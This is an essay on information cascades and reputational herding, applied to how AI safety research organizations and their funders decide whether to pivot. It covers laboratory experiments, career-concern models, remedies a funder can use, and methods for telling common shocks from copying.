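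Alevy, Haigh and List (2006), in *Information Cascades*, ran a similar experiment with 55 market professionals from the Chicago Board of Trade and 54 students. Groups of five or six played 15 rounds. In the simpler version, urn A held two balls marked *a* and one marked *b*, and urn B held the reverse, so the letter on a drawn ball matched the urn two-thirds of the time. Students earned $1 and professionals $4 for guessing the urn correctly, or they faced equivalent losses for wrong guesses.

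Of the 1,647 guesses, 78% matched what a perfect reasoner would guess if everyone else also reasoned perfectly. The more informative cases are the 441 in which such a reasoner would have gone against their own draw. People did so in 245 of them (56%), and 55 of those guesses were wrong about the urn.

| | Students | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses that matched perfect reasoning | 81% | 75% |
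| Went against their own draw when a cascade called for it | 61% | 49% |

The professionals relied more on their own draws, but they didn't earn significantly less. They also joined significantly fewer cascades on the wrong urn, which Alevy and colleagues attribute to the professionals' greater ability to judge the quality of earlier guesses. The effect of experience varied among the professionals, though, and day traders were much more likely than the others to join a cascade.

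A second version of the experiment tested whether people weigh evidence or just count it. The experimenters added four *a* balls to each urn, which made an *a* draw very weak evidence. Two *a* draws and one *b* then favour urn B by 50 to 36, despite the *a* majority. When counting and correct reasoning gave the same answer, students and professionals both got it right 76% of the time. When the two methods gave different answers, accuracy fell to 49% for students and 42% for professionals. A research organization makes the same mistake if it counts how many respected groups have pivoted without asking how much evidence each of them had.

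People in cascade experiments often copy others too little. *Do we follow others when we should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) pooled data from many of these experiments. Real players make mistakes, which makes copying them less profitable than the theory assumes, so the paper measured how well each choice actually paid. Cascades did eventually form, but people went against their own information only when they had a lot to gain by doing so.

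This counts against assuming that cascades are common. It is also mildly good news for groups, for the same reason that a little overconfidence helps them. It is hard to reconcile with Eyster and Rabin's model, in which people give earlier choices far too much weight. One possible reason is that laboratory subjects know that each person gets one draw and how reliable it is. Research organizations rarely know either about each other, or even how reliable their own pilots are.

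People who make the same choice may still be using their own evidence. In *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, Çelen and Kariv (2004) elicited people's beliefs as well as their choices, and used signals that could vary continuously in strength. This made it possible to distinguish people in a cascade, who would agree with the others whatever signal they saw, from people who agreed but would break away if they saw a strong enough contrary signal. Outside the laboratory, the closest equivalent would be to ask an organization what result would have kept it from pivoting.

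In a later experiment by Çelen, Kariv and Schotter, subjects could learn from a predecessor's action or from the predecessor's advice. They were more willing to follow the advice, although the two should have been equally informative. A published recommendation may therefore attract more followers than the same decision made without comment, even when it adds no evidence.

The standard experiments pay people only for being right. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, replicated the basic result and added a version that rewarded people for conforming to others, modeled on proceedings where people have a reason to give matching reports. They observed substantial cascades, but people rewarded for conforming may agree without finding the others' evidence convincing.

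### Songs and research papers

Two larger experiments are closer to how people choose what to work on, but they measure social influence in general rather than strict cascades, because neither has a correct answer that participants hold private evidence about.

In 2006, Salganik, Dodds and Watts let people download songs in several separate online markets where they could see what others had downloaded. If quality alone decided which songs became popular, the rankings should have been similar in every market. Bikhchandani and colleagues report that the correlation between markets was positive but very low, and consider this consistent with path dependence. But people may enjoy a song more when it is popular or try whatever is at the top of the list, so the result doesn't show that anyone ignored private evidence.

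Chupilkin (2026), in *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations*, adapted this design to research papers, with AI agents as the readers. Each of 1,000 agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, saw the titles and abstracts of the 114 regular research articles that the *American Economic Review* published in 2025 and chose which to read in full. The agents chose one after another in ten communities of 100. In five communities, each agent could see how many earlier agents had picked each paper. In the other five, agents chose independently.

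| | Independent | Could see earlier choices |
|---|---|---|
| Papers chosen per agent | 17.29 | 14.32 |
| Different papers chosen across five communities | 90 | 73 |
| Papers that made up 80% of a community's choices | 22.6 | 13.2 |

Agents that could see earlier choices picked fewer papers and concentrated on the same ones. The ranking barely changed, with a correlation of 0.953 between the two conditions, so most of the extra concentration was on papers that the model tended to pick anyway. Chance early leads also had some influence. In communities with visible counts, a paper that was ten percentage points ahead among the first ten agents was still about three points ahead among the other ninety. Without visible counts, the lead almost disappeared.

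A second experiment tested this directly, with 200 agents in twenty new communities. In each community, Chupilkin gave five fictitious earlier selections to a random half of twenty moderately popular papers. Agents chose papers with this head start 60% of the time and the same papers without it 14.45% of the time. The difference of about 46 percentage points (95% confidence interval 41 to 50) was no smaller among the last five agents than among the first five.

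This is strong evidence that an arbitrary head start can redirect attention, at least for this model over sequences of ten choices. It is weaker evidence about people, because the agents all ran on the same model and saw the same abstracts, so none knew anything the others didn't. The agents also lost nothing by choosing badly, since they never had to read the papers they picked, whereas a research organization that picks the wrong programme can lose years of work.

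## How concern for reputation makes experts conform

The organizations in the cascade models want only to make the right choice. A research lead whose next grant depends on a funder's opinion also wants to seem to have good judgment, and this sometimes leads to a different decision. Economists call this motive a *career concern*.

### Career concerns

Career concerns can be useful. The economist Eugene Fama argued in 1980 that managers often work hard without a performance contract because the labour market will judge them on their results. Holmström examined this idea with a model in *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999, first appeared in 1982). A manager's output is the sum of talent, effort and luck. Employers see only the total, and neither they nor the manager knows how talented the manager is. Pay depends on how talented employers think the manager is, so working harder now raises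 pay later.

Employers expect this extra effort and allow for it, so it doesn't fool them. The manager still has to make it, because anything less would look like a lack of talent. Holmström compares this to a rat race. Effort is usually highest early in a career, when employers know least about the manager, and falls as a track record builds up. Fama's conclusion holds only under narrow conditions, for example if talent keeps drifting and managers care as much about future pay as present pay. *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrected some mathematical errors in this part of Holmström's paper, but the qualitative results did not change.

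Concern for reputation does more harm when a manager has to choose projects. Suppose a manager has an even chance of being talented, and a project earns 1 if it succeeds and loses 1 if it fails. An untalented manager's project succeeds half the time, while a talented manager's succeeds with a probability that only the manager knows. The firm wants the manager to take on every project for which that probability is above 50%.

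If employers expect the manager to follow this rule, a success raises their estimate that the manager is talented from 50% to 60%, and a failure lowers it to 33%. A borderline project succeeds about half the time, so it leaves the estimate at about 47% on average. The manager would do better to say that nothing was worth investing in, and will propose a project only if the hidden probability is above 75%. Once employers expect this stricter rule, they hold failures against the manager even more, and the cutoff rises to 87.5%. Holmström shows that this process ends with the manager never investing.

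### Two organizations and a funder

In Holmström's model, a manager avoids risk to protect their reputation, but has nobody to copy. Scharfstein and Stein added a second manager, who sees the first manager's choice before making their own.

Suppose two research organizations decide one after the other whether to pivot. Half of all organizations are able, but none knows whether it is. Each of the two runs a pilot, which is right 80% of the time if the organization is able and 50% of the time if it isn't, so pilots are right 65% of the time on average. For now, the pilots are independent.

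Before any pilots, everyone gives the pivot a 60% chance of being right. Pivoting gains 1 if it is right and loses 2 if it is wrong, while staying put gains nothing. Pivoting is therefore worthwhile only if its chance of being right is above two-thirds. A funder sees both organizations' choices but not the pilots. It later learns whether the pivot was right and updates its estimate of how likely each organization is to be able. The organizations care only about this estimate.

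The first organization follows its pilot's result. A positive result raises the probability that the pivot is correct to 74%, and a negative one lowers it to 45%. In each case, the choice its pilot supports also gives it the better expected reputation.

Now suppose the first organization pivots and the second gets a negative pilot. The two results cancel, which leaves the probability at 60%. The average payoff from pivoting would be 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2, so the second organization should not pivot.

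Its reputation depends on what the funder expects. If the funder expects organizations to be sincere, meaning that they follow their evidence, it reads each choice as a pilot result. It then rates the second organization's chance of being able as follows:

- If its choice was right: (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.615
- If its choice was wrong: (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.286

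The second organization thinks the pivot is 60% likely to be right, so its expected ratings are:

- If it copies the pivot: 0.6 × 0.615 + 0.4 × 0.286 ≈ 0.48
- If it stays put: 0.4 × 0.615 + 0.6 × 0.286 ≈ 0.42

An organization gets a better reputation by copying because its rating depends only on whether it was right, not on how much a mistake costs. The pivot is more likely to be right than wrong, so it looks good even though it loses money on average.

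The funder can work this out too, so it expects the second organization to pivot whatever its pilot showed. It therefore learns nothing from the pivot and leaves the rating at 0.5. If the funder would take a refusal as a sign of a negative pilot, refusing brings an expected rating of only 0.42, so the second organization pivots regardless of its evidence.

The model allows outcomes other than copying. In the lecture slides *Reputational Herding*, Moreno de Barreda (2011) points out that the second organization could just as well always do the opposite of the first, since the funder would still learn nothing from its choice. Scharfstein and Stein assume that an organization that ignores its evidence makes the choice with the better expected payoff, which here is to copy.

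Conformity makes the second organization's work worse without improving its reputation on average. Its good and bad ratings average 0.5 whether it conforms or is always sincere. But once the first organization has pivoted, a sincere second one would gain 0.29 on average, while one that always copies gains 0.21. As in Holmström's rat race, the second organization can't escape by itself, because the funder would rate it lower for refusing to follow.

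If organizations cared only about results, no informational cascade would form at this point. An organization with a negative pilot would not pivot, because 60% is below the two-thirds it needs, so its choice would reveal its pilot's result to everyone after it. A cascade would start only after two sincere pivots in a row, when a third organization with a negative pilot would still put the probability at 74%. Concern for reputation makes the field stop using new evidence one organization earlier. The third organization then faces the same decision as the second and copies as well.

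Reputation can also prevent a cascade. Suppose the first organization does not pivot and the second gets a positive pilot, which again leaves the probability at 60%. An organization that cared only about results would not pivot whatever its pilot showed, so a cascade would start immediately. One that cares about its reputation pivots, because 0.48 is higher than 0.42. Pivoting loses 0.2 on average, but it shows later organizations that the second pilot was positive. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) observe in *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment* that misaligned motives can sometimes help a group combine its information.

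### Sharing the blame

In the example so far, being wrong alone hurts an organization's reputation no more than being wrong along with others. Scharfstein and Stein explained herding by dropping this assumption. They assumed that able managers all observe parts of the same truth, while less able ones observe unrelated noise. Able managers therefore tend to make the same mistakes when something unpredictable happens.

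In the simplest version, two able organizations always get the same pilot result, whether it is right or wrong. At the start, it is equally likely that both organizations are able, only the first is, only the second is, or neither is. If their pilots disagree, they can't both be able. The other three cases produce disagreement equally often, so they remain equally likely, and the second organization is able in only one of them. Disagreement alone therefore lowers its reputation from 1/2 to 1/3, before anyone knows who was right.

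The outcome then moves the rating up or down. These are the second organization's ratings from a funder that expects sincerity:

| Second organization's choice | Able organizations' pilots are independent | Able organizations always get the same result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the first, and was right | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Agreed with the first, and was wrong | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Disagreed with the first, and was right | 0.62 | 0.53 |
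| Disagreed with the first, and was wrong | 0.29 | 0.13 |

The right-hand column shows the effect called *sharing the blame*, in which a mistake damages an organization's reputation less when others made it too. If an organization makes the same mistake as the first, its reputation falls only slightly, from 0.50 to 0.46, because able organizations could easily have made that mistake together. If it is wrong alone, its reputation falls to 0.13. Being right alone is also worse for its reputation than being right along with others.

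In the example with a 60% prior, the second organization with a negative pilot now expects a rating of 0.57 if it copies and 0.29 if it stays put. The advantage of copying is about four times as large as it was with independent pilots.

How far this applies to research depends on why able people make mistakes. A funder should forgive everyone who tried a failed method if no competent group could have foreseen the problem, but if a careful group would have found it, the fact that others also missed it is no excuse.

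### Herding when mistakes are independent

Scharfstein and Stein thought that managers would herd only if able managers' mistakes were at least partly correlated. Ottaviani and Sørensen showed in their 2000 comment that herding generally doesn't require this correlation.

They criticize the assumption that a manager's signal reveals nothing about the manager's own ability. With pilots like these, that is true only if the pivot has exactly a 50% chance of being right before the pilot. If the chance is 60%, an able organization gets a positive result 56% of the time and a less able one 50% of the time, so a positive result is weak evidence of ability.

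Scharfstein and Stein's assumption is sufficient but not necessary for the first organization to be sincere. The first organization follows its pilot whenever the prior is between 35% and 65%, because within that range a contrary pilot result changes which choice is more likely to be right.

If the prior is above 50% but still within that range, as in the 60% example, the second organization copies a pivot even though the pilots are independent. A contrary pilot only cancels the first organization's result, which leaves the pivot more likely to be right than wrong.

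The assumption also can't hold for both organizations. If the probability starts at 50%, the first organization's choice moves it to 65% or 35% before the second runs its pilot. If that pilot contradicts the first organization's choice, the probability returns to exactly 50%, where copying and sincerity both give an expected rating of 0.45. Scharfstein and Stein's result depends on this tie, which correlated mistakes break in favor of copying. At almost any other starting probability, the two options would not be tied.

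Even the tie exists only because each pilot has two possible results. Ottaviani and Sørensen keep the prior at 50% and add an inconclusive result, which is equally common for able and less able organizations. With the numbers used here, the second organization always copies the first if fewer than about 40% of pilots are inconclusive. Above that share, it follows a pivot only if its own pilot is positive, so it treats an inconclusive result as a negative one when it should defer to the first organization.

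This criticism makes reputational herding more plausible in research, because the explanation no longer requires the best groups to make the same mistakes. If enough organizations choose one after another, a herd is certain to form whatever the prior. But reputational herding also becomes harder to distinguish from an informational cascade, because the two models predict the same choices when signals are independent and the stakes are equal on both sides.

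Correlation between pilots still matters if a pilot is occasionally decisive. With independent pilots, an organization that gets proof that the pivot is wrong will refuse to join, which exposes the mistake. If able organizations always get the same result, an organization with that proof may join anyway, because contradicting the first organization would show that they can't both be able. By Ottaviani and Sørensen's formula, this happens if the first organization has an even chance of being able and able organizations get decisive results 15% of the time, compared with 10% for the rest. Joining despite the proof is more likely when the first organization has a strong reputation and when able organizations are only slightly better at finding decisive evidence.

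### Why more detailed reports don't solve the problem

Finely graded choices help prevent cascades, but concern for reputation weakens this protection. *Professional advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) models an expert who can send any message. An evaluator later compares the message with the actual outcome. The strength of the expert's evidence can vary continuously, and the expert doesn't know their own ability.

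Suppose evidence runs from −1 (strongly against a programme) to +1 (strongly in favour), the programme will either work or fail, and experts' average ability is halfway up the ability scale. Suppose also that the evaluator takes reports at face value. If success and failure are equally likely beforehand, an expert with evidence of +0.5 would most like to claim +0.25. The milder claim earns less credit if the programme works but loses less if it fails. If everyone already thinks the programme is 80% likely to work, an expert with evidence of −0.5 would most like to claim +0.43.

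Evaluators can anticipate this, so they stop taking the reports at face value. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that at most two distinct messages can remain informative. At best, an expert can credibly convey which way the evidence points, but not how strong it is. When the prior is strong enough, reports contain no information.

The paper also considers experts who have independent evidence and report one after another. Each informative report makes later experts more confident about the answer, until they are so confident that they stop revealing their own evidence. The group therefore stops learning before it is certain. Long strategy documents may not prevent this in AI safety if the funder can't check their claims.

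### Deviating to look able

So far no organization has known whether it is able. One that does know may want to set itself apart.

*Herding over the career* (Avery and Chevalier, 1999) shows that managers herd if they have no private information about their own ability. If they have enough of it, they inefficiently *anti-herd*, deviating from others more than their evidence warrants in order to look able.

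Trueman (1994), in *Analyst Forecasts and Herding Behavior*, found that stock analysts release forecasts too close to existing expectations and to other analysts' earlier forecasts. His model is better known for this herding result, but Ottaviani and Sørensen take it to illustrate that people with prior knowledge of their ability have a reason to differentiate themselves.

Suppose the first organization in the worked example has pivoted without knowing whether it is able, and the second knows its own ability. The pivot is 74% likely to be right. If the second organization is able and its pilot is negative, that probability falls to 41%, so it doesn't pivot, as it shouldn't. A less able one knows its pilot is no better than a coin toss, so it should ignore the result and pivot, which would gain it 0.21 on average.

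But if every less able organization did this, only able ones would stay put, and staying put would prove ability. Less able organizations therefore stay put some of the time. With these numbers they do so about a third of the time, just often enough that either choice gives them the same expected rating. The excessive dissent comes from organizations that know their evidence is poor and are imitating the confidence of better ones.

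Anti-herding is wasteful, but here it is less harmful than conformity. The second organization gains 0.31 on average, compared with 0.21 if it always copied the first and 0.35 if it always made the best use of what it knew.

Real organizations probably have only a rough idea of how able they are. Ottaviani and Sørensen consider a case where each organization gets a private hint, promising or unpromising, about its own ability. With the accuracy figures used here, a 50% prior and independent pilots, everyone conforms unless a promising hint means at least a 55% chance of being able. If able organizations always get the same result, the threshold rises to 67%. When the chance falls between those two figures, organizations conform only because they can share the blame.

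Experts who know their own ability may still conform. Dasgupta and Sarafidis (2005) model administrators, who are skilled at carrying out solutions rather than identifying the right one. They all receive the same information about the problem, and each knows their own ability, but unless some choose at random, their choices don't depend on anything they know privately. Research leads are partly administrators in this sense, since running a programme well takes a different skill from picking the right one.

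### What a funder can do

The funder in the worked example is judging fairly, because being wrong is evidence of lower ability. Organizations would therefore have little reason to believe the funder if it promised to ignore mistakes. But the funder can change what it sees and when it asks, and it can make organizations care more about results.

The funder could judge the reasoning behind a decision as well as the outcome. If the funder can see the second organization's negative pilot, it no longer has to guess the result from the decision. The organization's expected rating is then 0.42 whether it pivots or stays put, so it has no reason to copy. This works if the reasoning includes things the funder can check, such as data, code and records of failed runs.

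It fails if organizations can hide their pilots. The second organization would rather hide a contrary result, because a rating of 0.42 is worse than the 0.5 it would get if nobody knew about the pilot. Holmström describes a similar problem inside firms, where managers who must back up every proposal with evidence their superiors can verify can still leave out projects they don't want to propose. The funder therefore needs a way to know which pilots took place, such as paying for them or asking organizations to register them in advance.

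Judging an organization's reasoning is much less useful when the funder can't check it. An organization can say that it had strong evidence against the pivot, but Ottaviani and Sørensen's 2006 result implies that the funder shouldn't rely on claims about how strong the evidence was. This limit is most severe when the existing consensus is strong, which is also when a funder most needs to hear good contrary evidence.

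Even an honest reader of verified evidence will rate dissenters lower at first. When most people are probably right, a result that contradicts them is probably wrong, and because able organizations get fewer wrong results, it suggests that the dissenter is less able. The 0.42 rating reflects this inference, not prejudice against dissent. The funder can correct the rating only by waiting to see what happens.

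The timing of reviews therefore matters. If the funder rates the second organization before anyone knows whether the pivot was right, and expects sincerity, it gives 0.56 for agreeing and 0.42 for disagreeing. The advantage of copying is then about twice what it was when the funder would know the outcome. Without outcomes, even the first organization would pivot whatever its pilot showed, because the pivot seemed more likely to be right from the start. In AI safety, it can take years to find out whether a research programme was a good idea, and grants usually come up for renewal sooner.

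A funder can also ask each organization for its view before any of them has heard the others. In the worked example, this is enough to make organizations answer sincerely again. An organization with a negative pilot that doesn't know what the first one chose puts the probability at 45%, and expects a rating of 0.47 if it says no and 0.43 if it says yes. But asking early works only before a consensus has formed. When the prior is above 65%, the favourite is the safer answer even after a negative pilot.

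Another option is to give organizations a stake in the results. Holmström suggests that a stock option could suit a manager better than a share of the firm, because it rewards success without adding to the penalty for failure. In the worked example, copying lowers the second organization's expected results by 0.2 and raises its expected reputation by about 0.07. The organization will be sincere if it values one unit of results at least a third as much as a rise in its rating from 0 to 1. If able organizations always get the same pilot result, it has to value results about four times as much.

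A funder could get a similar effect by making less depend on its opinion, for example by committing to longer grants. But people would then have less reason to work hard, because concern for reputation also motivates effort. Stock options aren't available at AI safety nonprofits either, and it is hard to see what would replace them when nobody can measure how much harm a research programme prevented.

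Rewarding independence by favouring groups that disagree with the consensus would give organizations a reason to disagree whatever their evidence showed. *Anti-herding and strategic consultation* (Levy, 2004) studies decision makers who care about their reputations and finds that they contradict public information and other people's recommendations too often. Some refuse to consult advisers even when the advice is free. Advisers who care only about getting a good decision then distort their recommendations, because they expect the decision maker to overreact against them. A funder that rewarded dissent could therefore get less honest advice and more dissent than the evidence supports.

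## How to tell the explanations apart

A funder can't choose the right remedy for conformity without knowing why its grantees moved together. Knowing which organizations pivoted, and when, is rarely enough to work this out.

### Why a list of pivots is not enough

Suppose a pivot has a payoff of 1 if it is right and -1 if it is wrong. An organization that cares only about results should pivot whenever the pivot is more likely to be right than wrong. One that cares only about its reputation will often do the same, because its funder rates it higher for being right. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that the two models produce the same choices if pilots have two possible results and independent errors, and the payoffs are symmetric like these.

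With unequal stakes, either kind of herding can occur without the other. Suppose, as in the previous section's example, that the pivot starts with a 50% chance of being right and pilots are right 65% of the time on average. One organization has pivoted, and the next gets a negative pilot result, which brings the chance back to 50%.

If the pivot gains 3 when right and loses 2 when wrong, it gains 0.5 on average. An organization that cares about results will then pivot whatever its pilot showed, which starts a cascade. An organization that cares about its reputation has no reason to copy if pilots are independent, because both choices have the same expected rating. If the pivot instead gains 2 when right and loses 3 when wrong, it loses 0.5 on average and no cascade forms. But if able organizations tend to make the same mistakes, an organization worried about its reputation will copy anyway.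 A pivot that loses on average but spreads after only one or two moves therefore fits reputational herding better than a cascade.

Close agreement between organizations doesn't reveal much either. Hirshleifer and Teoh cite Nelson's (2001) finding that behaviour is often less correlated in a cascade than it would be if all the evidence were public, since public evidence leads everyone to the right choice. They suggest looking for strong agreement with poor accuracy. That is hard to do in AI safety while nobody knows which programmes were right.

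The review *Informational cascades in financial markets* finds that existing measures can't test for cascades directly and that the evidence from real markets is inconclusive. Researchers can still rule out some explanations by checking the assumptions behind them. Bikhchandani and Sharma point out that investors rarely learn of each other's holdings soon enough to copy them in an individual stock, so intentional herding is unlikely at that level. Similarly, two organizations that each decided before hearing of the other's plans can't have copied each other, even if they announced their decisions in the same week.

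### What each explanation predicts

The table compares what the five explanations predict. The predictions for cascades and reputational herding come mostly from the models in earlier sections, while the others are more informal inferences. "Shared funder" means a funder that influences its grantees only through money. If grantees follow a funder's opinions to look competent, that counts as reputational herding.

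| | Informational cascade | Reputational herding | Common shock | Payoff complementarity | Shared funder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If nobody judged them | Still pivot | Choose on the merits, so some might not pivot | Still pivot | Still pivot if others do | Still pivot if the money depends on it |
| Anonymous and signed answers | Much the same | More doubt when anonymous | Much the same | Much the same | More mention of money when anonymous |
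| Modest contrary public evidence | Some stop pivoting | Some stop, unless they can share the blame | Small change if the original evidence was strong | Little change while others stay | Little change until the funder moves |
| Seeing others' reasons | Large change if many hidden results were negative | Little change unless the evaluator sees them too | Little change | Little change | Little change |
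| Junior and established actors | Those with weaker evidence copy more | Those with less secure reputations often copy more | Those whose work the news affects most move first | Those who gain most from shared tools and partners move first | Those who depend most on the funder move first |
| Failing alone or together | No difference | Worse alone if able groups tend to make the same mistakes | No difference | Worse alone because the work itself suffers | Depends on the terms of the grant |

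No single row is enough to tell the explanations apart. Actors who would pivot even if nobody judged them are probably not protecting a reputation, but they may not be in a cascade either. *Reputational Herding in Financial Markets* (Roider and Voskort, 2016) found that a sizable fraction of investors in a laboratory market followed an established trend even without reputational incentives.

Anonymous answers are more useful when people report what their own evidence showed as well as whether they support the pivot. In both kinds of herding, some organizations should have contrary evidence that they set aside. An organization in a cascade has no reason to hide that evidence, but one protecting its reputation might disclose it only anonymously. If hardly anyone has contrary evidence, a common shock becomes more likely.

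Fragility is a limited test for telling cascades from reputational herds. Cascades break easily, but Bikhchandani and Sharma describe reputational herds as fragile too. In the previous section's example with a 60% prior, the second organization copies a pivot despite its own negative pilot. If someone then publishes a negative result as accurate as one pilot, the organization's estimate that the pivot is right falls from 60% to 45%. If pilots are independent, it stops copying, as an organization in a cascade might.

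If able organizations always get the same pilot result, the organization needs much more evidence to change its mind, because being wrong alone is so damaging. It keeps copying until its estimate falls to about 12%, which would take four such negative results. A herd that survives modest bad news is therefore probably not a simple cascade, unless its members have counted the same evidence many times.

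The news also has to be new to the people who hear it. The econometrician Manski argued in *Economic Analysis of Social Interactions* (2000) that information can change or end imitation that rests on beliefs, but shouldn't affect imitation that comes from wanting to act like others. His example is the American crack epidemic. Young people in the 1980s may have seen their peers enjoying the drug, while those in the 1990s may have seen what it did to long-term users. If so, an information campaign might have worked early on but would have been unnecessary later. Similarly, if organizations ignore a negative report whose contents they already knew, their lack of response is only weak evidence about why they pivoted.

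Comparing junior and established actors can also mislead. Hirshleifer and Teoh describe a model by Zwiebel (1995) in which observers judge managers against an industry benchmark. Middling managers choose the standard project, which makes this comparison more accurate, while very good and very poor managers deviate. Averages for junior and senior staff could therefore look similar even when everyone worries about their reputation. Established groups may also have better evidence, in which case the cascade model would also predict that they copy less. A better test would compare people with similar evidence but different job security.

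Some actors admit failure at the same time even though they didn't copy each other's choice of project. In a model by Rajan (1994) that Hirshleifer and Teoh summarise, banks delay setting aside money for bad loans because setting it aside makes them look incompetent. It looks less bad when other banks do the same, so one bank's admission can set off many others. Research groups might likewise all admit within a few months that a method had failed, after doubting it privately for much longer.

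People can also be penalized for failing alone when no one is judging their ability. Bikhchandani and Sharma describe a model by Maug and Naik (1996) in which an investor's pay falls when a benchmark does better. The investor moves towards the benchmark's portfolio partly because it contains information and partly because of the pay scheme. A funder that tied grants to performance relative to other groups could create the same incentive, so the grant terms are worth reading before attributing herding to reputation.

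The explanations can also overlap. Drehmann and colleagues (2007) note that many, if not most, real examples of herding involve some payoff externality, a category that includes payoff complementarity.

### Why asking what is likely to work can mislead

Someone can believe that a pivot is probably right and still think it isn't worth making, so asking people whether they think the pivot is right isn't enough to test for reputational herding.

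A research lead can think a pivot is probably right without thinking the chance is high enough to justify joining. The second organization in the example with a 60% prior is in this position, since it would need a chance above two-thirds to justify pivoting. A lead who joins to protect their reputation can therefore still honestly say, even in an anonymous survey, that the pivot is probably right, and so can a lead in a cascade.

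The opposite mistake is to infer conformity from researchers' doubts about their own programmes. Suppose a programme has a 30% chance of success, and gains 4 if it succeeds but loses 1 if it fails. It is worth 0.5 on average, so a research lead may sincerely pursue it while expecting it to fail. In a field that funds long shots, a survey showing that most people expect their own programmes to fail would not be evidence of conformity.

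A better survey would ask each person how likely the pivot is to be right and how likely it would have to be for the pivot to be worth making. Someone in a cascade should give a higher number for the first question than the second, even if their own pilot was negative. Someone whose first number is lower but who pivots anyway must have another reason. Further questions could test for reputation by asking what they would do if nobody found out their choice, for a shared funder by asking what they would do if their funding were guaranteed, and for payoff complementarity by asking what they would do if the other groups left.

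Many economists distrust answers like these because people have little incentive to give them carefully or honestly. Manski thinks this distrust rests on narrow evidence, such as the failure of one type of survey question in the 1950s. He reports that people give coherent and useful answers about their expectations. Çelen and Kariv also used people's stated beliefs to separate cascades from other herds in the laboratory. This evidence supports asking about probabilities more than it supports asking about motives, since people may not recognise or admit that they are protecting their reputation.

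### The reflection problem

Without surveys, a researcher would have to infer copying from behaviour. *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (Manski, 1991) calls the difficulty of doing this the *reflection problem*. Manski later compared it to watching a person and their mirror image move at almost the same time. Someone who knew nothing about mirrors couldn't tell whether the person moved the image, the image moved the person, or something else moved both.

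Manski distinguishes three reasons why members of a group might behave alike:

- *Endogenous effects*: each member responds to what the others do. An organization pivots because its peers have.
- *Contextual effects*: each member responds to what the others are like. An organization moves towards engineering work because its peers employ many engineers, whether or not those peers have pivoted.
- *Correlated effects*: members have similar characteristics or face similar conditions. They may have read the same report or have the same funder.

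A simple version of his model shows the problem. Suppose each organization moves a share of its budget equal to *a* + *bm*, where *m* is the average share moved across the field. Here *a* is the share it would move for its own reasons and *b* is how strongly it responds to others. Averaging over all the organizations gives *m* = *a* + *bm*, so

*m* = *a* / (1 − *b*)

Suppose the average is 60%. Each organization could have moved 60% without any copying (*a* = 0.6, *b* = 0), or it could have moved only 6% alone and copying multiplied this by ten (*a* = 0.06, *b* = 0.9). Both cases give the same average, however many organizations the researcher observes.

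More detailed data can help if the news affects some organizations more than others. Suppose a researcher scores each organization from 0 to 1 by how much of its old work the newest AI systems made obsolete, and finds that within a group of peers, organizations that score 1 move 30 percentage points more of their budget than those that score 0. But when two groups' average scores differ by 1, the average shares of budget they move differ by 60 points. Copying could explain why the effect is twice as large between groups, in which case the formula gives *b* = 0.5.

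This calculation only works if scores vary within groups and average scores differ between them. If everyone in a group had the same score, the researcher would see the 60-point difference but not the 30-point one. The calculation also assumes no contextual effects or hidden causes. For example, organizations might move more when their peers' work becomes obsolete, regardless of how those peers respond. Manski shows that, in his linear model, data on outcomes can't separate such an effect from copying.

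The researcher also has to know who watches whom. An AI safety organization might follow the whole field, groups in its own city, or only people working on the same technical problem. The researcher can't tell which from behaviour alone, because a group's average is by definition made up of its members' behaviour. Data on what organizations did can therefore never disprove a claim that they copy each other within some group. Asking each organization which others' decisions it follows would help.

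### Experiments, timing and outside groups

Random assignment solves part of the problem because chance, rather than a shared cause, determines what applicants see. Before asking grant applicants for their plans, a funder could show a random subset of them what other groups plan to do. If applicants are responding only to a common shock, seeing those plans should have little effect on their own. The funder could also randomly make some applicants' answers anonymous and randomly show some applicants the reasons for other groups' plans. In a cascade, seeing others' plans should affect signed and anonymous answers about equally, and seeing the reasons could change the answers again. In reputational herding, seeing others' plans should affect signed answers more.

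The experiment has limits. Applicants may already know what others are doing, or find out from each other, even if the funder withholds that information. Manski warns that the unit of analysis in such experiments is the group, not the individual, so a convincing study needs many separate groups. A field as small as AI safety may not have enough of them. Groups formed for an experiment may also behave differently from real ones.

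Knowing the order of decisions can help too. Manski notes that a model in which people respond to others' past behaviour can avoid the reflection problem, but only if the researcher already knows how long the response takes. Dated memos and grant applications would be better evidence of the order than announcements, because organizations may decide months before they publish anything. Even then, a later decision doesn't prove copying, since the same news may have reached one organization before another.

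Anyone who can see the private evidence can also use the order of the pivots as a test. In both kinds of herding, the first organization to pivot should have had a positive pilot, while later ones would have pivoted whatever their pilots showed. A smaller share of the later organizations' pilots should therefore be positive. If pilots are right 60% of the time and the pivot was a mistake, only about 40% of those later pilots would be positive. A common shock gives no reason to expect this difference.

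To test whether the news was enough to cause the pivot, researchers could look at groups outside the field that saw the same public evidence and faced similar choices, but did not follow AI safety organizations or share their funders. If these groups made the same change at the same time, a common shock would be more likely. Cohen-Cole (2004) shows formally that the reflection problem can disappear when a model includes influence between groups as well as within them. But university labs and forecasters may read the same blogs as AI safety researchers, and those who don't may have different goals.

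### How a few observations would change the odds

Each of these tests gives only partial evidence, but several together can change the odds considerably. In this example with invented numbers, one explanation is the main cause of a pivot. Before looking at the case, a researcher assigns a 40% probability to a common shock, 20% to a shared funder, 15% each to a cascade and reputational herding, and 10% to payoff complementarity.

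The researcher then makes three observations:

- Comparable groups outside the field did not pivot. This has a 20% chance if the cause was a common shock and an 80% chance under every other explanation.
- Organizations with other funders pivoted just as often. This has a 20% chance if the cause was a shared funder and an 80% chance otherwise.
- Anonymous answers were much more doubtful than signed ones. This has a 60% chance under reputational herding, 40% with a shared funder and 20% otherwise.

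After each observation, the researcher multiplies the probability of each explanation by the chance of seeing that observation if that explanation were true, then rescales the results so they add up to 100%.

| Explanation | At the start | After comparing outside groups | After comparing funders | After comparing answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common shock | 40% | 14% | 18% | 11% |
| Shared funder | 20% | 29% | 9% | 11% |
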